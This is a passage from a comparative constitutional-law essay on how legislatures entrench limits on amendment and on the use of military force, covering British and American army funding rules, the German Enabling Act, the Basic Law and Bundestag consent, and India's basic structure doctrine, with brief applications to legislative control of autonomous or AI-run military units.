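Parliament can remove the British rule with an ordinary Act, passed by simple majorities. Deleting section 382 would make the discipline law permanent. Parliament could repeal the Bill of Rights ban in the same way, although judges would probably require express words because they treat the Bill of Rights as a constitutional statute. Parliament already used ordinary legislation to relax the rule in the 1950s, when it replaced annual Acts with five-yearly ones.

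The American limit is part of the Constitution, so changing it normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then the approval of 38 of the 50 states. Critics of the draft Constitution complained that two years was laxer than the British practice of annual votes. Madison answered, in the same essay, that nothing in the British constitution obliged Parliament to vote every year, whereas the American one set a maximum for Congress. His point also applies to the veto over AI-run units, since a legislature could extend an expiry date set in an ordinary statute.

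Two opinions from executive lawyers took weapons out of the American clause without an amendment, and Congress accepted the opinions. A constitutional expiry rule is hard to repeal, but if its wording doesn't cover what makes the force dangerous, officials can leave the rule in place and avoid its limit on spending.

### Formality and bargaining power

Renewal is nearly always a formality. Parliament renewed the Armed Forces Act 2006 in 2011, 2016 and 2021, and approved the orders needed in between. During the last full renewal, *The UK's New Armed Forces Bill* (2021), from the defence think tank RUSI, described approval as "not in doubt", even though opposition parties called the bill a missed opportunity. In the 2025 debate on one of these orders, the opposition spokesman said it might appear "a mere formality" and promised his party would not vote against it. Congress also funds the army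 every year, though often late.

The usual reply is that legislators can bargain with the threat of a lapse even if they never carry it out. The 2025 debate is a mild example. The opposition spokesman used it to press the minister on the prosecution of Northern Ireland veterans and on human rights claims against troops who might go to Ukraine. It was useful to have the minister answer questions in the House, but a debate without a deadline could have achieved that too.

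British politicians have twice considered using the threat of letting the army's annual Act lapse for larger political aims. In early 1784 Charles James Fox and his Commons majority delayed the Mutiny Bill to try to force William Pitt out as prime minister. The existing Act was due to expire on 25 March, and Fox's own supporters feared a lapse almost as much as the government did. His majority fell to a single vote on 8 March, the bill went through the next day, and Pitt won the election that followed. In 1914 the Conservative leader, Andrew Bonar Law, planned to have the Lords amend the annual army bill so that the government could not use troops against opponents of Irish self-government in Ulster before an election. Many in his party were alarmed at the risk to the army, and he dropped the plan in March.

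The American case went better for the legislature. In March 1877 Congress adjourned without funding the army, because Democrats in the House wanted to stop the use of troops to support Republican state governments in the South. The army went unpaid from July until November, but in those months it still fought the Nez Perce and was deployed during a national railway strike. In June 1878 Congress used the next army appropriation to ban using the army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an Act of Congress expressly allowed it. This ban, the Posse Comitatus Act, is still in force.

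The Democrats succeeded because they could limit one use of the army without abolishing it, and because President Hayes needed the money. A government is under pressure to accept such terms only if a lapse would hurt it. With an army of soldiers, it risks refusals and desertion within months. If the units are machines that Congress has already paid for, the government can wait much longer, and the legislature has less to bargain with.

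## Germany: from the Enabling Act to permanent limits on amendment

In March 1933, Adolf Hitler's government obtained a two-thirds majority from sitting members of parliament, whereas the South African government of the 1950s had to manufacture one. Hitler's government used its majority to let the cabinet make law without parliament. The Basic Law, the constitution West Germans wrote in 1949, protects some principles from amendment by any majority. Judges later found that it also requires parliament to consent to military deployments, which is the closest existing model of a legislative veto over the use of force.

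### The Enabling Act as law

The Enabling Act of 23 March 1933 had five articles. It opened by stating that it "meets the requirements for legislation altering the Constitution", as translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*. Article 1 allowed the cabinet to enact laws, including the budget and government borrowing. Article 2 allowed those laws to depart from the constitution, so long as they did not affect the position of the Reichstag, the elected parliament, or the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the state governments. The president's powers were to remain unchanged. Under Article 5, the Act would lapse on 1 April 1937, or sooner if another cabinet replaced Hitler's.

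On paper, the Enabling Act was a delegation of power rather than an abdication, since it had an end date and left parliament in place. Hitler told the Reichstag that he would use the power only in emergencies.

Article 76 of the 1919 Weimar constitution permitted an amendment if two-thirds of the Reichstag's members were present and two-thirds of those present agreed. When the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act, stormtroopers packed the building and deputies voted under threat of violence. The police had already arrested the Communist deputies and some Social Democrats or driven them into hiding. The next day's *Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung*, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted*, gave the result as 441 to 94, though historians usually put the votes in favour at 444. Only the Social Democrats voted against.

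The Reichstag had 647 members, so 216 absentees could have prevented a valid vote. The Communists and Social Democrats together held 201 seats. To keep a boycott from blocking the vote, the government first had the Reichstag change its rules of procedure so that members who stayed away without leave counted as present. This change needed only an ordinary majority, and it weakened a constitutional safeguard without amending it.

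The promises in Article 2 did not last long. In July 1933 the cabinet banned every party except the Nazis. In February 1934 it abolished the Reichsrat, two weeks after a new Reichstag authorised the cabinet to make constitutional law, and in August it merged the presidency with Hitler's own office. When the conservative leader Alfred Hugenberg left the cabinet in June 1933, nobody with any power treated his departure as the change of government that would have ended the Act.

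The Reichstag survived and renewed the Enabling Act in 1937 and 1939. By then it contained no opposition, because the cabinet had used its delegated power to decide who could stand for election. An expiry rule protects a legislature only if the people whose authority is due to expire cannot choose the members who vote on renewing it.

### Anschütz against Schmitt

Leaving aside the threats, the Reichstag's power to pass such an Act depended on whether there were limits on what a constitutional amendment could change, which constitutional lawyers had disputed for several years. Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the leading commentary on the Weimar constitution, held that there were none. He argued that Article 76 prescribed a majority and made no exceptions, so a large enough majority could turn the republic into a monarchy or abolish the states. In his view the constitution was at the legislature's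 disposal, not above it.

The text of the Weimar constitution supported Anschütz. France had forbidden any proposal to change its republican form of government in 1884, but the Weimar drafters included no such exception. Practice also supported him, since the Reichstag had often passed, by two-thirds majorities, laws that departed from the constitution without altering its wording. During the inflation crisis of 1923, one such law had let the cabinet override basic rights for a time.

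Carl Schmitt argued in *Constitutional Theory* (1928) that the power to amend the Weimar constitution was limited. He distinguished the constitution, meaning the people's fundamental decision to live under a certain kind of government, from the individual provisions in the document. The amending power could alter the provisions but not destroy the constitution, because the power itself came from the constitution. In his view, Article 76 therefore did not authorise two-thirds of the Reichstag to set up an absolute monarchy or a Soviet republic.

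Schmitt's view better explains why a power to amend might not include a power to abolish. But it gives no procedure for finding out what the people have decided, and Schmitt's own conduct showed how serious this weakness is. By his theory, an amendment that let a cabinet override the constitution should have been void. Yet he welcomed the Enabling Act within days, joined the Nazi Party in May, and later that year described the election of March 1933 as a plebiscite that had made Hitler the nation's leader. Anschütz, whose theory allowed the Act, gave up his chair at Heidelberg because he could not teach the new order's law.

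No court resolved the dispute. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act* reports that German judges were among the few people who might have challenged the Nazis, but that they regarded Hitler's government as legitimate. Schmitt's limit needed a court willing to apply it, and Anschütz's reading gave judges a respectable reason not to.

### What the Basic Law changed

The drafters of the 1949 Basic Law responded to the Enabling Act in several provisions. Gesetze im Internet publishes the text as *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*.

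Article 79(1) requires an amendment to change the text of the Basic Law expressly. The Enabling Act had left the Weimar constitution's text untouched, so in 1934 the text still provided for free speech and an independent Reichsrat. A majority that wanted to give the cabinet such powers today would have to write into the Basic Law that the cabinet may disregard it. The rule makes such a change visible but does not prevent it. The Bundestag, the present parliament, loosened the rule in 1954 as West Germany prepared to rearm. For certain treaties, including those that serve the country's defence, a clarifying sentence in the Basic Law is enough.

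Article 79(2) requires the votes of two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. A government therefore gains nothing by keeping its opponents out of the chamber. In the Reichstag of 1933, this rule would have required 432 votes. The Enabling Act received more than that, but under this rule the Catholic Centre Party, with some 73 deputies, could have blocked it. Under Article 76, the government's other supporters made up about 370 of the 538 members present, enough for two-thirds of those present even if every Centre deputy had attended and voted no.

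Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, known as the eternity clause, protects from amendment the division of the country into states, their participation in law-making, and the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Like Schmitt's theory, it puts some parts of the constitution beyond amendment, but it lists them, so judges can enforce the limits without having to decide what the German people fundamentally want.

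In ordinary times, Article 80 allows a statute to let ministers make regulations only if it specifies the content, purpose and scope of the power. In 1951 the Constitutional Court explained that a statute fails this test if nobody can foresee from it when and to what end ministers will use the power. The Enabling Act would fail because it named no subject and no purpose beyond its title.

A two-thirds majority could amend Article 80, however, just as it could change the majority that Article 79(2) requires. Only the eternity clause would still bind a government with as many votes as Hitler's. No German court has struck down an amendment for violating that clause, though courts have reviewed several.

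### Does the eternity clause protect itself?

Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects. A two-thirds majority might therefore delete it first and then amend Articles 1 and 20, a route that Suber assumes is open.

Most German lawyers think this route is closed, and the reasoning in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) supports them. The case concerned the Lisbon Treaty, which reorganised the European Union. The judges said that the constituent power of the German people had set "an insurmountable limit to any future political development". The people's representatives had no mandate to alter the constitution's identity as they saw fit, so a breach of Article 79(3) also encroaches on the constituent power. On this account, the clause is an instruction from the people to their representatives, who cannot cancel it.

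The argument may also imply that the two-thirds requirement can never change, since that too is an instruction from the constituent power, and few lawyers think so. A narrower version avoids this difficulty. Deleting the clause would have no purpose except to make the protected principles amendable, so the deletion itself affects those principles and falls under the ban. This is close to Lord Nicholls's reasoning about two steps in *Jackson*. The narrower version seems better, although the Constitutional Court has never had to choose between them.

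Article 146 provides one lawful way around the clause, because under it the Basic Law ceases to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people comes into force. In 2009 the judges left open whether even the people would remain bound by dignity, freedom and equality if they replaced the Basic Law in this way. They did hold that Germany could surrender its statehood to a European federation only by the directly declared will of the people, not by a decision of the legislature.

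### An army of parliament

The Basic Law does not say that the Bundestag must approve sending troops abroad. In 1993 the government sent soldiers to a United Nations operation in Somalia, ships to enforce an embargo in the Adriatic, and crews for surveillance aircraft monitoring a no-fly zone over Bosnia. The opposition Social Democrats sued, as did the Free Democrats, who were in the governing coalition. On 12 July 1994 the Constitutional Court held that the Basic Law allowed such missions, but that the government had to obtain the Bundestag's consent to each deployment, normally in advance.

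According to Langenfeld's *Mitwirkung des Bundestages bei Auslandseinsätzen der Bundeswehr*, the judges derived this rule by combining several provisions. A former Article 59a had required a decision of the Bundestag before the armed forces went into action, and parliament did not mean to drop that requirement when it deleted the article in 1968 for other reasons. German constitutional tradition since 1918 also supported the requirement, and the Basic Law subjects the military to close parliamentary control through a defence committee, a parliamentary commissioner and the budget. The judges concluded that the constitution makes the army an "army of parliament" rather than leaving its power to the executive.

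The Bundestag's research service notes that as late as 1987 the court had stressed the executive's primacy in foreign affairs, and that it first required parliament's consent to particular missions in an interim ruling on Somalia in June 1993. Critics object that the Basic Law's express provisions on parliament and the military could be a complete list, in which case the judges added to it. Many scholars who accept the result prefer to base it on the general principle that parliament must take the essential decisions itself. Hufeld's *25 Jahre wehrverfassungsrechtlicher Parlamentsvorbehalt* (2019) defends the judgment as restoring the good tradition that began in 1918.

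Whatever its foundation, the rule has constitutional rank, as the law professor Hans-Detlef Horn told a Bundestag hearing in 2016. The government in the Australian or British examples could try to repeal such a rule by statute, but a German government with 55 per cent of the seats can't. It would need two-thirds of both chambers.

According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release (1994), the Bundestag approves military deployments by simple majority, and the government then decides their size and duration. The legislature may set the details of parliament's role by statute, but it may not reduce that role below a constitutional minimum. Because the constitution itself prescribes the simple majority, a German statute that required a two-thirds majority for each deployment would probably be void.

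The Bundestag set out the details in the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005. The government must apply for consent, stating the mission's purpose, area, duration and cost, and the maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the application but not amend it, and it can later withdraw its consent. In an emergency the government may act first and seek consent afterwards. Zimmermann, of the Bundestag's research service, explains that the government must recall the troops if the Bundestag then refuses.

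Bald, Barandat, Brzoska and colleagues (2014) reported in *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes* that the Bundestag had approved every request since the Act came into force, more than 70 in all. They treat this as proof that the Act does not hinder deployments. It could equally show that a majority that chose the chancellor seldom votes against the chancellor's missions. In November 2001 Gerhard Schröder tied the vote on sending troops against al-Qaeda to a vote of confidence in himself, and won by two votes more than he needed. The record also leaves out missions that ministers never proposed because they expected to lose. Bald and colleagues mention a suspicion that extending the Afghan mission to the south was one of them.

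The Federal Constitutional Court has enforced the rule when the government tried to avoid it. In early 2003, before the Iraq war, German soldiers flew over Turkey in NATO surveillance aircraft without a parliamentary vote. The aircraft were unarmed, but the court (2008) noted that they could be used to direct fighters, that they had a surveillance range of 400 kilometres or more, and that Germans made up about a third of the crews. It held that the government should have asked parliament for consent. Consent is required as soon as there are concrete grounds to expect that German soldiers will become involved in fighting, and judges review that question in full.

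### Does the eternity clause cover consent?

Bald and colleagues read the Lisbon judgment as placing the Bundestag's consent in the unamendable core of the constitution, though the judgment is less clear than that. If they are right, no majority could abolish the Bundestag's veto.

The judgment puts the consent requirement "beyond the reach of European integration". The judges held that Germany could not even join a treaty change under which a majority of member states could order its soldiers into a European mission. They based this on the requirements of peace and democracy, and counted control over the use of armed force among the matters crucial to a democracy's ability to govern itself. Article 79(3), the eternity clause, sets the outer limit on European integration in German law, so a requirement that no treaty can displace looks like part of what the clause protects.

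But the judges also derived the requirement from Article 24(2), on joining systems of collective security, and explained that this article prevails over the one on European integration because it is more specific. Article 24(2) is an ordinary provision that a two-thirds majority can amend. The judgment does not expressly protect the Bundestag's consent from a German constitutional amendment.

If the Bundestag gave the chancellor the power to order German soldiers into combat, a later Bundestag with the votes could take it back, but it could not by itself recover that power from the European Union. Britain and France are democracies, and neither country's constitutional law requires parliament to consent before a deployment. Germany had no army when the Basic Law was written in 1949, so the drafters cannot have had the Bundestag's vote on deployments in mind when they wrote the eternity clause.

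The court has also read the clause narrowly before. In 1970 it upheld, by five judges to three, an amendment that let the secret services tap telephones without informing the people affected and replaced review by the courts with review by a body parliament chose. The majority thought that Article 79(3) forbids abandoning the protected principles but permits adjusting them for good reason. By that standard, an amendment that replaced prior consent with a power to recall the troops would probably survive. The court would be much more likely to strike down an amendment that left the Bundestag with no means of stopping a deployment, because armed force would then be under no democratic control.

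### Soldiers and machines

Under the Act of 2005 (Bundesgesetzblatt 2005), armed forces are deployed when soldiers of the Bundeswehr, the German military, "are involved in armed operations" or can be expected to be. The Bundestag's research service was still applying this definition in 2024. If a government sent armed machines abroad without soldiers, it could argue that the Act did not apply.

The argument is weak where soldiers steer the machines. A pilot who fires a missile by remote control from a base in Germany is involved in an armed operation, even though he is at no risk. The judges required consent for the crews over Turkey even though they carried no weapons. Bald and colleagues nevertheless warned in 2014 that armed drones, including those flown from German soil, and cyber operations could open gaps in the Act, and urged the Bundestag to close them in advance.

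An autonomous weapon is harder to fit in. Soldiers may load and launch it, which perhaps involves them in whatever it does next. That connection is weak if a contractor maintains the weapon, software chooses the target and the launch order is weeks old. If the civilian intelligence service operates it, no soldier is involved.

The constitutional rule behind the Act is worded more broadly. The headnotes of the 1994 judgment, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr (July 12, 1994)*, require approval for "any deployment of armed forces" and do not mention soldiers. Later judgments do mention soldiers, but those cases involved soldiers and nobody argued about machines. Most of the reasons for the rule also apply to unmanned forces. The Lisbon judgment refers to the interests of soldiers, the interests of other people affected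 by military action, and the risk of serious entanglement. Only the soldiers' interests are absent when a force is unmanned. The judges have also said that they will resolve doubts about the rule in parliament's favour. A court would therefore have good grounds to require consent for a large force of autonomous weapons, but the Bundestag could remove the doubt by a simple majority vote to add unmanned systems to the Act's definition.

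The emergency exception may be the larger problem. In February 2011 German military aircraft evacuated civilians from Libya within hours, and the government never sought the Bundestag's consent. In 2015 the Constitutional Court held, in a judgment reproduced by Omnilex (2015), that the consent rule covers armed missions abroad whether or not they resemble war. But if an emergency justified the order and the mission ended before the Bundestag could consider it, the government need not seek approval afterwards. This is reasonable for a rescue, since a vote on a finished mission can't recall anyone. But machines could finish much larger operations in the same few hours. The Bundestag could then only demand information, and sue if it doubted there had been an emergency.

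The consent rule also applies only abroad. At home, Article 87a(4) of the Basic Law expressly lets the government use soldiers against organised and armed insurgents if the police cannot cope. The government does not need prior consent, but it must stop if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it. A drafter who wanted to cover AI-run units could combine this rule with the one for foreign missions.

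### Protecting the court

The eternity clause and the consent rule both depend on the Constitutional Court. Until December 2024 the Basic Law contained little about the court beyond its jurisdiction and the rule that the Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half its judges. An ordinary statute fixed the number of judges, their terms of office and the division into two panels called senates. A government with a bare majority in the Bundestag could have added a third senate and tried to steer the important cases to it, much as South Africa's government enlarged the Appellate Division in 1955.

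The experience of Poland and Hungary and the rise of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) prompted the amendment. After the Polish election of 2015, the new majority refused to seat judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected, and it passed ordinary statutes that hampered the constitutional court's work. On 19 December 2024, two months before an early election, the Bundestag voted by 600 to 69 to write the structure of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court into the Basic Law. The AfD opposed the change, which the Bundesrat approved the next day.

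Article 93 now provides that the court is independent of the other constitutional bodies and has two senates of eight judges each. Judges serve for twelve years, retire at 68 at the latest, cannot be re-elected and stay in office until a successor takes over. Article 94 makes the court's decisions binding on all other public authorities. If one chamber fails to fill a vacancy in time, a statute may let the other chamber fill it.

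These provisions would have helped against Poland's government, which lacked the votes to amend the constitution, but would not have stopped Hungary's, which had two-thirds of the seats from 2010. The amendments also left some important rules in the ordinary statute, including the majorities the judges need to decide cases and the requirement that judges win two-thirds of the votes in the Bundestag. Supporters of the two-thirds requirement did not entrench it because a party with a third of the seats could then have blocked appointments permanently.

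That fear was realistic. At the election of February 2025 the AfD and the Left Party together won 216 of 630 seats, so the centre parties can no longer reach two-thirds without one of them. In July 2025 the Bundestag postponed the election of three judges after Christian Democrats withdrew support for one nominee, and it did not fill the posts until September. A coalition tired of such delays could lower the two-thirds threshold by an ordinary vote and then fill the Bundestag's half of the court on its own as seats became vacant.

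## India: courts that strike down constitutional amendments

India's constitution has no eternity clause like Germany's, but the Supreme Court has struck down several constitutional amendments under the basic structure doctrine, which seven of thirteen judges adopted in 1973.

Article 368 sets out how Parliament amends the constitution. *Why the Two-Thirds Mark Matters in Parliament* (Singh, 2026) explains that an amendment needs a special majority in each house, meaning more than half of all members and two-thirds of those present and voting. For some subjects, half of the state legislatures must also agree. Amending Article 368 itself requires their agreement, which is a form of double entrenchment, but the article puts no subject beyond amendment.

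Another provision, Article 13(2), forbids the state to make any "law" that takes away or abridges the fundamental rights in Part III of the constitution, such as equality, free speech and, at that time, property. If a constitutional amendment counts as a law, Parliament can't use one to reduce those rights.

### Golaknath and Parliament's reply

After independence, Indian governments broke up large estates, and landowners sued to defend their right to property. In 1951 Parliament amended the constitution to add the Ninth Schedule, a list of statutes that nobody could challenge for breaching fundamental rights. The Supreme Court upheld this amendment that year and a similar one in 1965. In the 1965 case, Justice J. R. Mudholkar asked whether changing a basic feature of the constitution would be an amendment or a rewriting of part of the document.

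The Golaknath family of Punjab, who stood to lose much of their farmland, asked the Supreme Court to reconsider. In *Golaknath v State of Punjab* (1967), the court held by six votes to five that an amendment is a "law" under Article 13(2), so Parliament could not use Article 368 to abridge fundamental rights. Chief Justice Subba Rao wanted to avoid undoing seventeen years of land reform, so he applied the ruling only to future amendments, and the family lost.

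*Golaknath* protected the wrong things. It barred Parliament from taking away or limiting the rights in Part III, including a landowner's right to compensation, but left most of the provisions on elections, Parliament and the courts open to any change. Under its reasoning, Parliament could have abolished elections by constitutional amendment.

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's party won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, the Lok Sabha, in 1971, and her government used that majority to reverse the decision. The 24th Amendment provided that Parliament exercises constituent power when it amends the constitution, that it may add to, vary or repeal any provision, and that Article 13 does not apply to amendments. The 25th Amendment replaced the right to "compensation" for property with a right to an "amount", so that judges could not ask whether the sum was adequate. It also added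 Article 31C, under which laws to spread the ownership of resources or break up concentrations of wealth could not be challenged for violating the rights to equality, the basic freedoms or property. If a law declared that it served these aims, no court could ask whether it did.

### Whether "amend" includes "destroy"

Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, sued in 1970 over state land reform Acts that threatened the monastery's estates. Parliament put two of the Acts in the Ninth Schedule through the 29th Amendment, and he extended his challenge to the new amendments. Thirteen Supreme Court judges, the court's largest bench ever, heard argument for 68 days.

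In the opinion reproduced in BnB Legal's *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*, Chief Justice S. M. Sikri thought it did not matter whether *Golaknath* was right, and wrote that the more important question was how far the amending power extends. The headnote to the Supreme Court of India's *His Holiness Kesavananda Bharati Sripadagalavaru v. State of Kerala* (1973) states the question as whether "amendment" includes a power to abrogate the constitution or alter its basic structure.

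Justice H. R. Khanna gave the answer that later courts have followed. He reasoned that to amend a document, in the ordinary sense of the word, is to change it without replacing it. Article 368 itself provided that once the president assents, "the Constitution shall stand amended", so something recognisable as the old constitution has to remain. Parliament could therefore alter any article, including those on fundamental rights, but it could not use the power to replace the constitution with a different one. Khanna's examples of such a replacement were turning the democracy into a dictatorship or a hereditary monarchy, and abolishing the two houses of Parliament.

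Carl Schmitt had made a similar argument about the Weimar constitution, and the Heidelberg scholar Dieter Conrad brought it to India. In a 1965 lecture at Banaras Hindu University, Conrad asked whether a ruling party that saw its majority shrinking could amend Article 368 to let the president amend the constitution on the prime minister's advice. Such an amendment would have resembled the Enabling Act. Lawyers for the landowners in *Golaknath* used the lecture, and Khanna cited Conrad's work.

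The six dissenting judges replied that Article 368 contained no exceptions and that "amendment" can cover repeal. They thought that a generation that cannot change its constitution lawfully may do so by revolution. But several of them accepted that Parliament could not repeal the constitution and leave nothing in its place, which weakens their position. If the meaning of "amendment" excludes total repeal, then the power to amend has some limit, and the disagreement is about where that limit lies. Replacing every article with a single one giving all power to the prime minister would leave something in place, but it is hard to see why this should count as an amendment if total repeal does not.

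### Counting eleven opinions

The thirteen judges delivered eleven opinions on 24 April 1973, because two pairs wrote jointly. No opinion had majority support, so readers have to count the judges on each side of each question to find out what the court decided.

Sikri and five others (Shelat, Grover, Hegde, Mukherjea and Reddy) held that the constitution as a whole implied limits on the amending power, and that these limits protected the core of the fundamental rights. Ray, Palekar, Mathew, Beg, Dwivedi and Chandrachud held that there were no such limits. Khanna agreed with Sikri's group that Parliament could not destroy the basic structure, which gave that view a majority of seven. He also held that property was not part of the basic structure, and he agreed with Ray's group that fundamental rights could be amended, which gave that view a majority of seven as well.

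| Question | Result | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Can an amendment destroy the basic structure? | No | Sikri's six and Khanna |
| Is the first part of Article 31C valid? | Yes | Ray's six and Khanna |
| Can a declaration stop judges from asking whether a law serves the aims in Article 31C? | No | Sikri's six and Khanna |

Khanna was therefore the only judge on the winning side each time. All thirteen judges upheld the 24th Amendment, though the majority read it as leaving the limit in place. Outlook India's *Kesavananda Bharati's Case* quotes a later opinion in which Ray described the 29th Amendment both as upheld unanimously and as affirmed by seven judges to six. Both descriptions can be right, because every judge accepted the amendment but six would still have let courts test whether the two Kerala Acts damaged a basic feature.

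After the opinions, Sikri circulated a one-page statement headed "The View by the Majority". LegalFly's *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala (1973)* reports that nine of the thirteen judges signed it. The statement's second point was that Article 368 does not let Parliament alter the constitution's basic structure or framework. Two of the signatories, Palekar and Chandrachud, had rejected that proposition in their own opinions, so they can only have been certifying what the majority had decided. Critics still argue that the statement has no legal force and that Khanna's reasoning differed too much from that of the other six judges to form a majority with them. The objection has some merit as a reading of the 1973 opinions, but it matters little in practice now because later benches have adopted the rule.

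The seven judges did not agree on a list of basic features, though every list included democracy in some form. Sikri named the supremacy of the constitution, a republican and democratic form of government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism. Shelat and Grover added the dignity of the individual, the unity of the nation and the mandate to build a welfare state. Hegde and Mukherjea left out federalism and included the essential individual freedoms. Reddy stressed parliamentary democracy and the three branches of the state.

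The government responded the next day. Sikri was retiring, and by custom the most senior remaining judge would succeed him. The government instead appointed Ray. Shelat, Hegde and Grover, the three judges it passed over, had all been in the majority, and they resigned.

### The Prime Minister's election

In June 1975 the Allahabad High Court annulled Indira Gandhi's 1971 election to Parliament because she had used government officials in her campaign, and barred her from elected office for six years. She appealed to the Supreme Court. Within two weeks of the ruling, the president, on her advice, proclaimed an emergency, and the police arrested opposition leaders, including members of Parliament.

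In August, Parliament passed the 39th Amendment in a few days, just before the appeal was due to be heard. It took disputes over the election of the prime minister and the speaker away from the courts. It also declared any earlier judgment against such an election void and the election still valid. Jagran Josh's *Beyond Kesavananda Bharati* lists free and fair elections, the rule of law and judicial review as the features the court relied on when it struck down the amendment in November 1975.

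Four of the five judges on that bench, Ray, Mathew, Beg and Chandrachud, had denied in 1973 that the doctrine existed, but they now treated it as binding. Mathew reasoned, narrowly and persuasively, that Parliament had exercised judicial power by deciding a particular lawsuit in favour of a particular person without applying any law to the facts. He held that the power to amend the constitution did not include judicial power.

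Gandhi kept her seat even though the amendment failed, because Parliament had also passed an ordinary Act that changed the election statute retrospectively. Under the changed statute, the conduct the High Court had condemned was no longer an offence. The Supreme Court upheld the changes and allowed her appeal.

Days after this judgment, Ray convened another thirteen-judge bench to reconsider *Kesavananda*. The advocate Nani Palkhivala, who had argued the case against the government in 1973, objected that no party had properly asked for a review. Ray dissolved the bench after two days of argument. Khanna had also used the election case to clarify his 1973 opinion. He explained that fundamental rights could be basic features, but that no right was immune from amendment merely because it was in Part III.

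### Detention without review

The doctrine did not help the roughly 110,000 people whom the government detained without trial during the emergency, some under an internal security law and the rest under defence rules. A presidential order suspended everyone's right to ask a court to enforce the guarantees of equality, liberty and protection against arbitrary arrest. Nine High Courts held that they could still examine whether a detention complied with the detention statute itself.

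In *ADM Jabalpur v Shivkant Shukla*, decided in April 1976, the Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to one, holding that nobody could challenge a detention in court while the order was in force, even on the ground that an official had acted unlawfully or in bad faith. During the hearing, Khanna asked the Attorney General whether there would be a remedy if a policeman killed someone out of personal enmity. The Attorney General answered that, on his argument, there would be none while the emergency lasted. Khanna dissented, holding that the state had no power to take life or liberty without legal authority, and that this was true before the constitution existed. In January 1977 the government passed him over for chief justice, and he resigned.

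Ray, Beg and Chandrachud had struck down the 39th Amendment less than six months earlier. The two positions are legally compatible because the basic structure doctrine limits amendments, and the detentions relied on emergency powers that had been in the constitution since 1950. When counsel argued that the rule of law was a basic feature, the majority replied that the emergency provisions were part of the constitution's rule of law. A government with broad enough emergency powers can therefore do a great deal of harm without amending the constitution.

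In their contests with the government up to 1976, the judges had mostly protected their own authority while the government got the result it wanted. The landowners lost in *Golaknath*, the Kerala Acts stayed in the Ninth Schedule after *Kesavananda*, and Gandhi remained prime minister. To help the detainees in the detention case, the judges would have had to order the release of people the government wanted to keep in prison, and only Khanna was willing to do so. The Supreme Court formally overruled the detention decision in 2017, in a case on privacy. D. Y. Chandrachud, whose father had voted with the majority in 1976, wrote the leading opinion.

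### A limited power that tries to make itself unlimited

Parliament passed the 42nd Amendment in late 1976 in direct response to *Kesavananda*. Legitquest's *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors v. Union Of India & Ors* reproduces the two clauses that the amendment added to Article 368. Clause (4) provided that nobody could question an amendment "in any court on any ground". Clause (5) declared, "for the removal of doubts", that there was "no limitation whatever on the constituent power of Parliament" to amend.

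Gandhi lost the election of March 1977. The new government undid much of the 42nd Amendment and tried to replace the judges' doctrine with a democratic procedure. Its bill would have let Parliament change certain fundamentals, including the secular and democratic character of the constitution, free elections and the independence of the judiciary, only if voters approved in a referendum. Gandhi's party still had enough seats in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, to defeat the referendum clause, so clauses (4) and (5) remained in the constitution.

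Minerva Mills, a textile company in Karnataka, challenged them. The central government had taken over its management in 1971 and nationalised it in 1974, and Parliament had put the nationalisation Act in the Ninth Schedule. The owners argued that the amendments protecting the Act were void. When the five judges ruled in May 1980, Gandhi was back in office with another two-thirds majority in the Lok Sabha.

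All five judges struck down both clauses. The reasoning in the Supreme Court of India's *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. Vs. Union of India & Ors* (1980) runs as follows:

1. Parliament is a creature of the constitution and has only the powers the constitution gives it. The power to amend is one of them.
2. That power is limited, as *Kesavananda* held, because it does not extend to destroying the basic structure.
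3. Clause (5) is itself an amendment. Parliament made it by using the limited power, so it is valid only if it falls within the limits.
4. If Parliament could use the limited power to remove the limit, there would have been no point in imposing one. Parliament would need two amendments to destroy the basic structure instead of one.
5. The limit is therefore itself a basic feature. Without it Parliament would stand above the constitution that created it.
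6. Clause (5) tries to remove a basic feature, so it is void.

Chief Justice Chandrachud, who had dissented in 1973, wrote for the majority that "the power to destroy is not a power to amend" and that someone given a limited power cannot use it to "convert the limited power into an unlimited one".

The fourth step rules out the two-stage route that defeated the unprotected two-thirds rules in New South Wales and Queensland. Lord Nicholls reasoned the same way in *Jackson*. On the court's account, Parliament did not impose this condition, so Gavan Duffy's point in *Trethowan* that whoever imposes a condition can remove it does not apply.

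The court struck down clause (4) because a limit that no court can enforce has no effect in practice. Justice P. N. Bhagwati noted that the words "on any ground" were wide enough to cover a breach of procedure, which the drafters may not have intended. Parliament could have ignored the two-thirds rule and passed an amendment by a simple majority, and nobody could have challenged it in court. The clause would have turned Article 368 into what he called a paper requirement.

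This reasoning depends on the second step. Someone who thinks the amending power had no limits in 1950 can accept that a limited power cannot enlarge itself and still consider clause (5) valid, because the clause would only have confirmed what was already true. The clause's opening words take this position, and Bhagwati replied that *Kesavananda* had left no doubt to remove. The reasoning in *Minerva Mills* therefore protects any existing limit from removal but does not prove that one exists.

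The framers also expected Parliament to amend Article 368, since they listed it among the provisions whose amendment needs the consent of half the states. On the court's reading, this permits changes to the procedure but not to the basic structure limit. It is less clear whether Parliament and the states could lower the two-thirds majority to a simple one. The basic structure would remain formally protected, but a government with 55 per cent of the seats could then alter everything else.

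In August 1980 a member of the Rajya Sabha said the judgment undermined Parliament's role and asked the law minister whether the government would nullify it (Rajya Sabha, *Supreme Court judgement in the Minerva Mils Case*, 1980). The government never did, and official copies of the constitution still print clauses (4) and (5) with a footnote recording that the court has declared them invalid.

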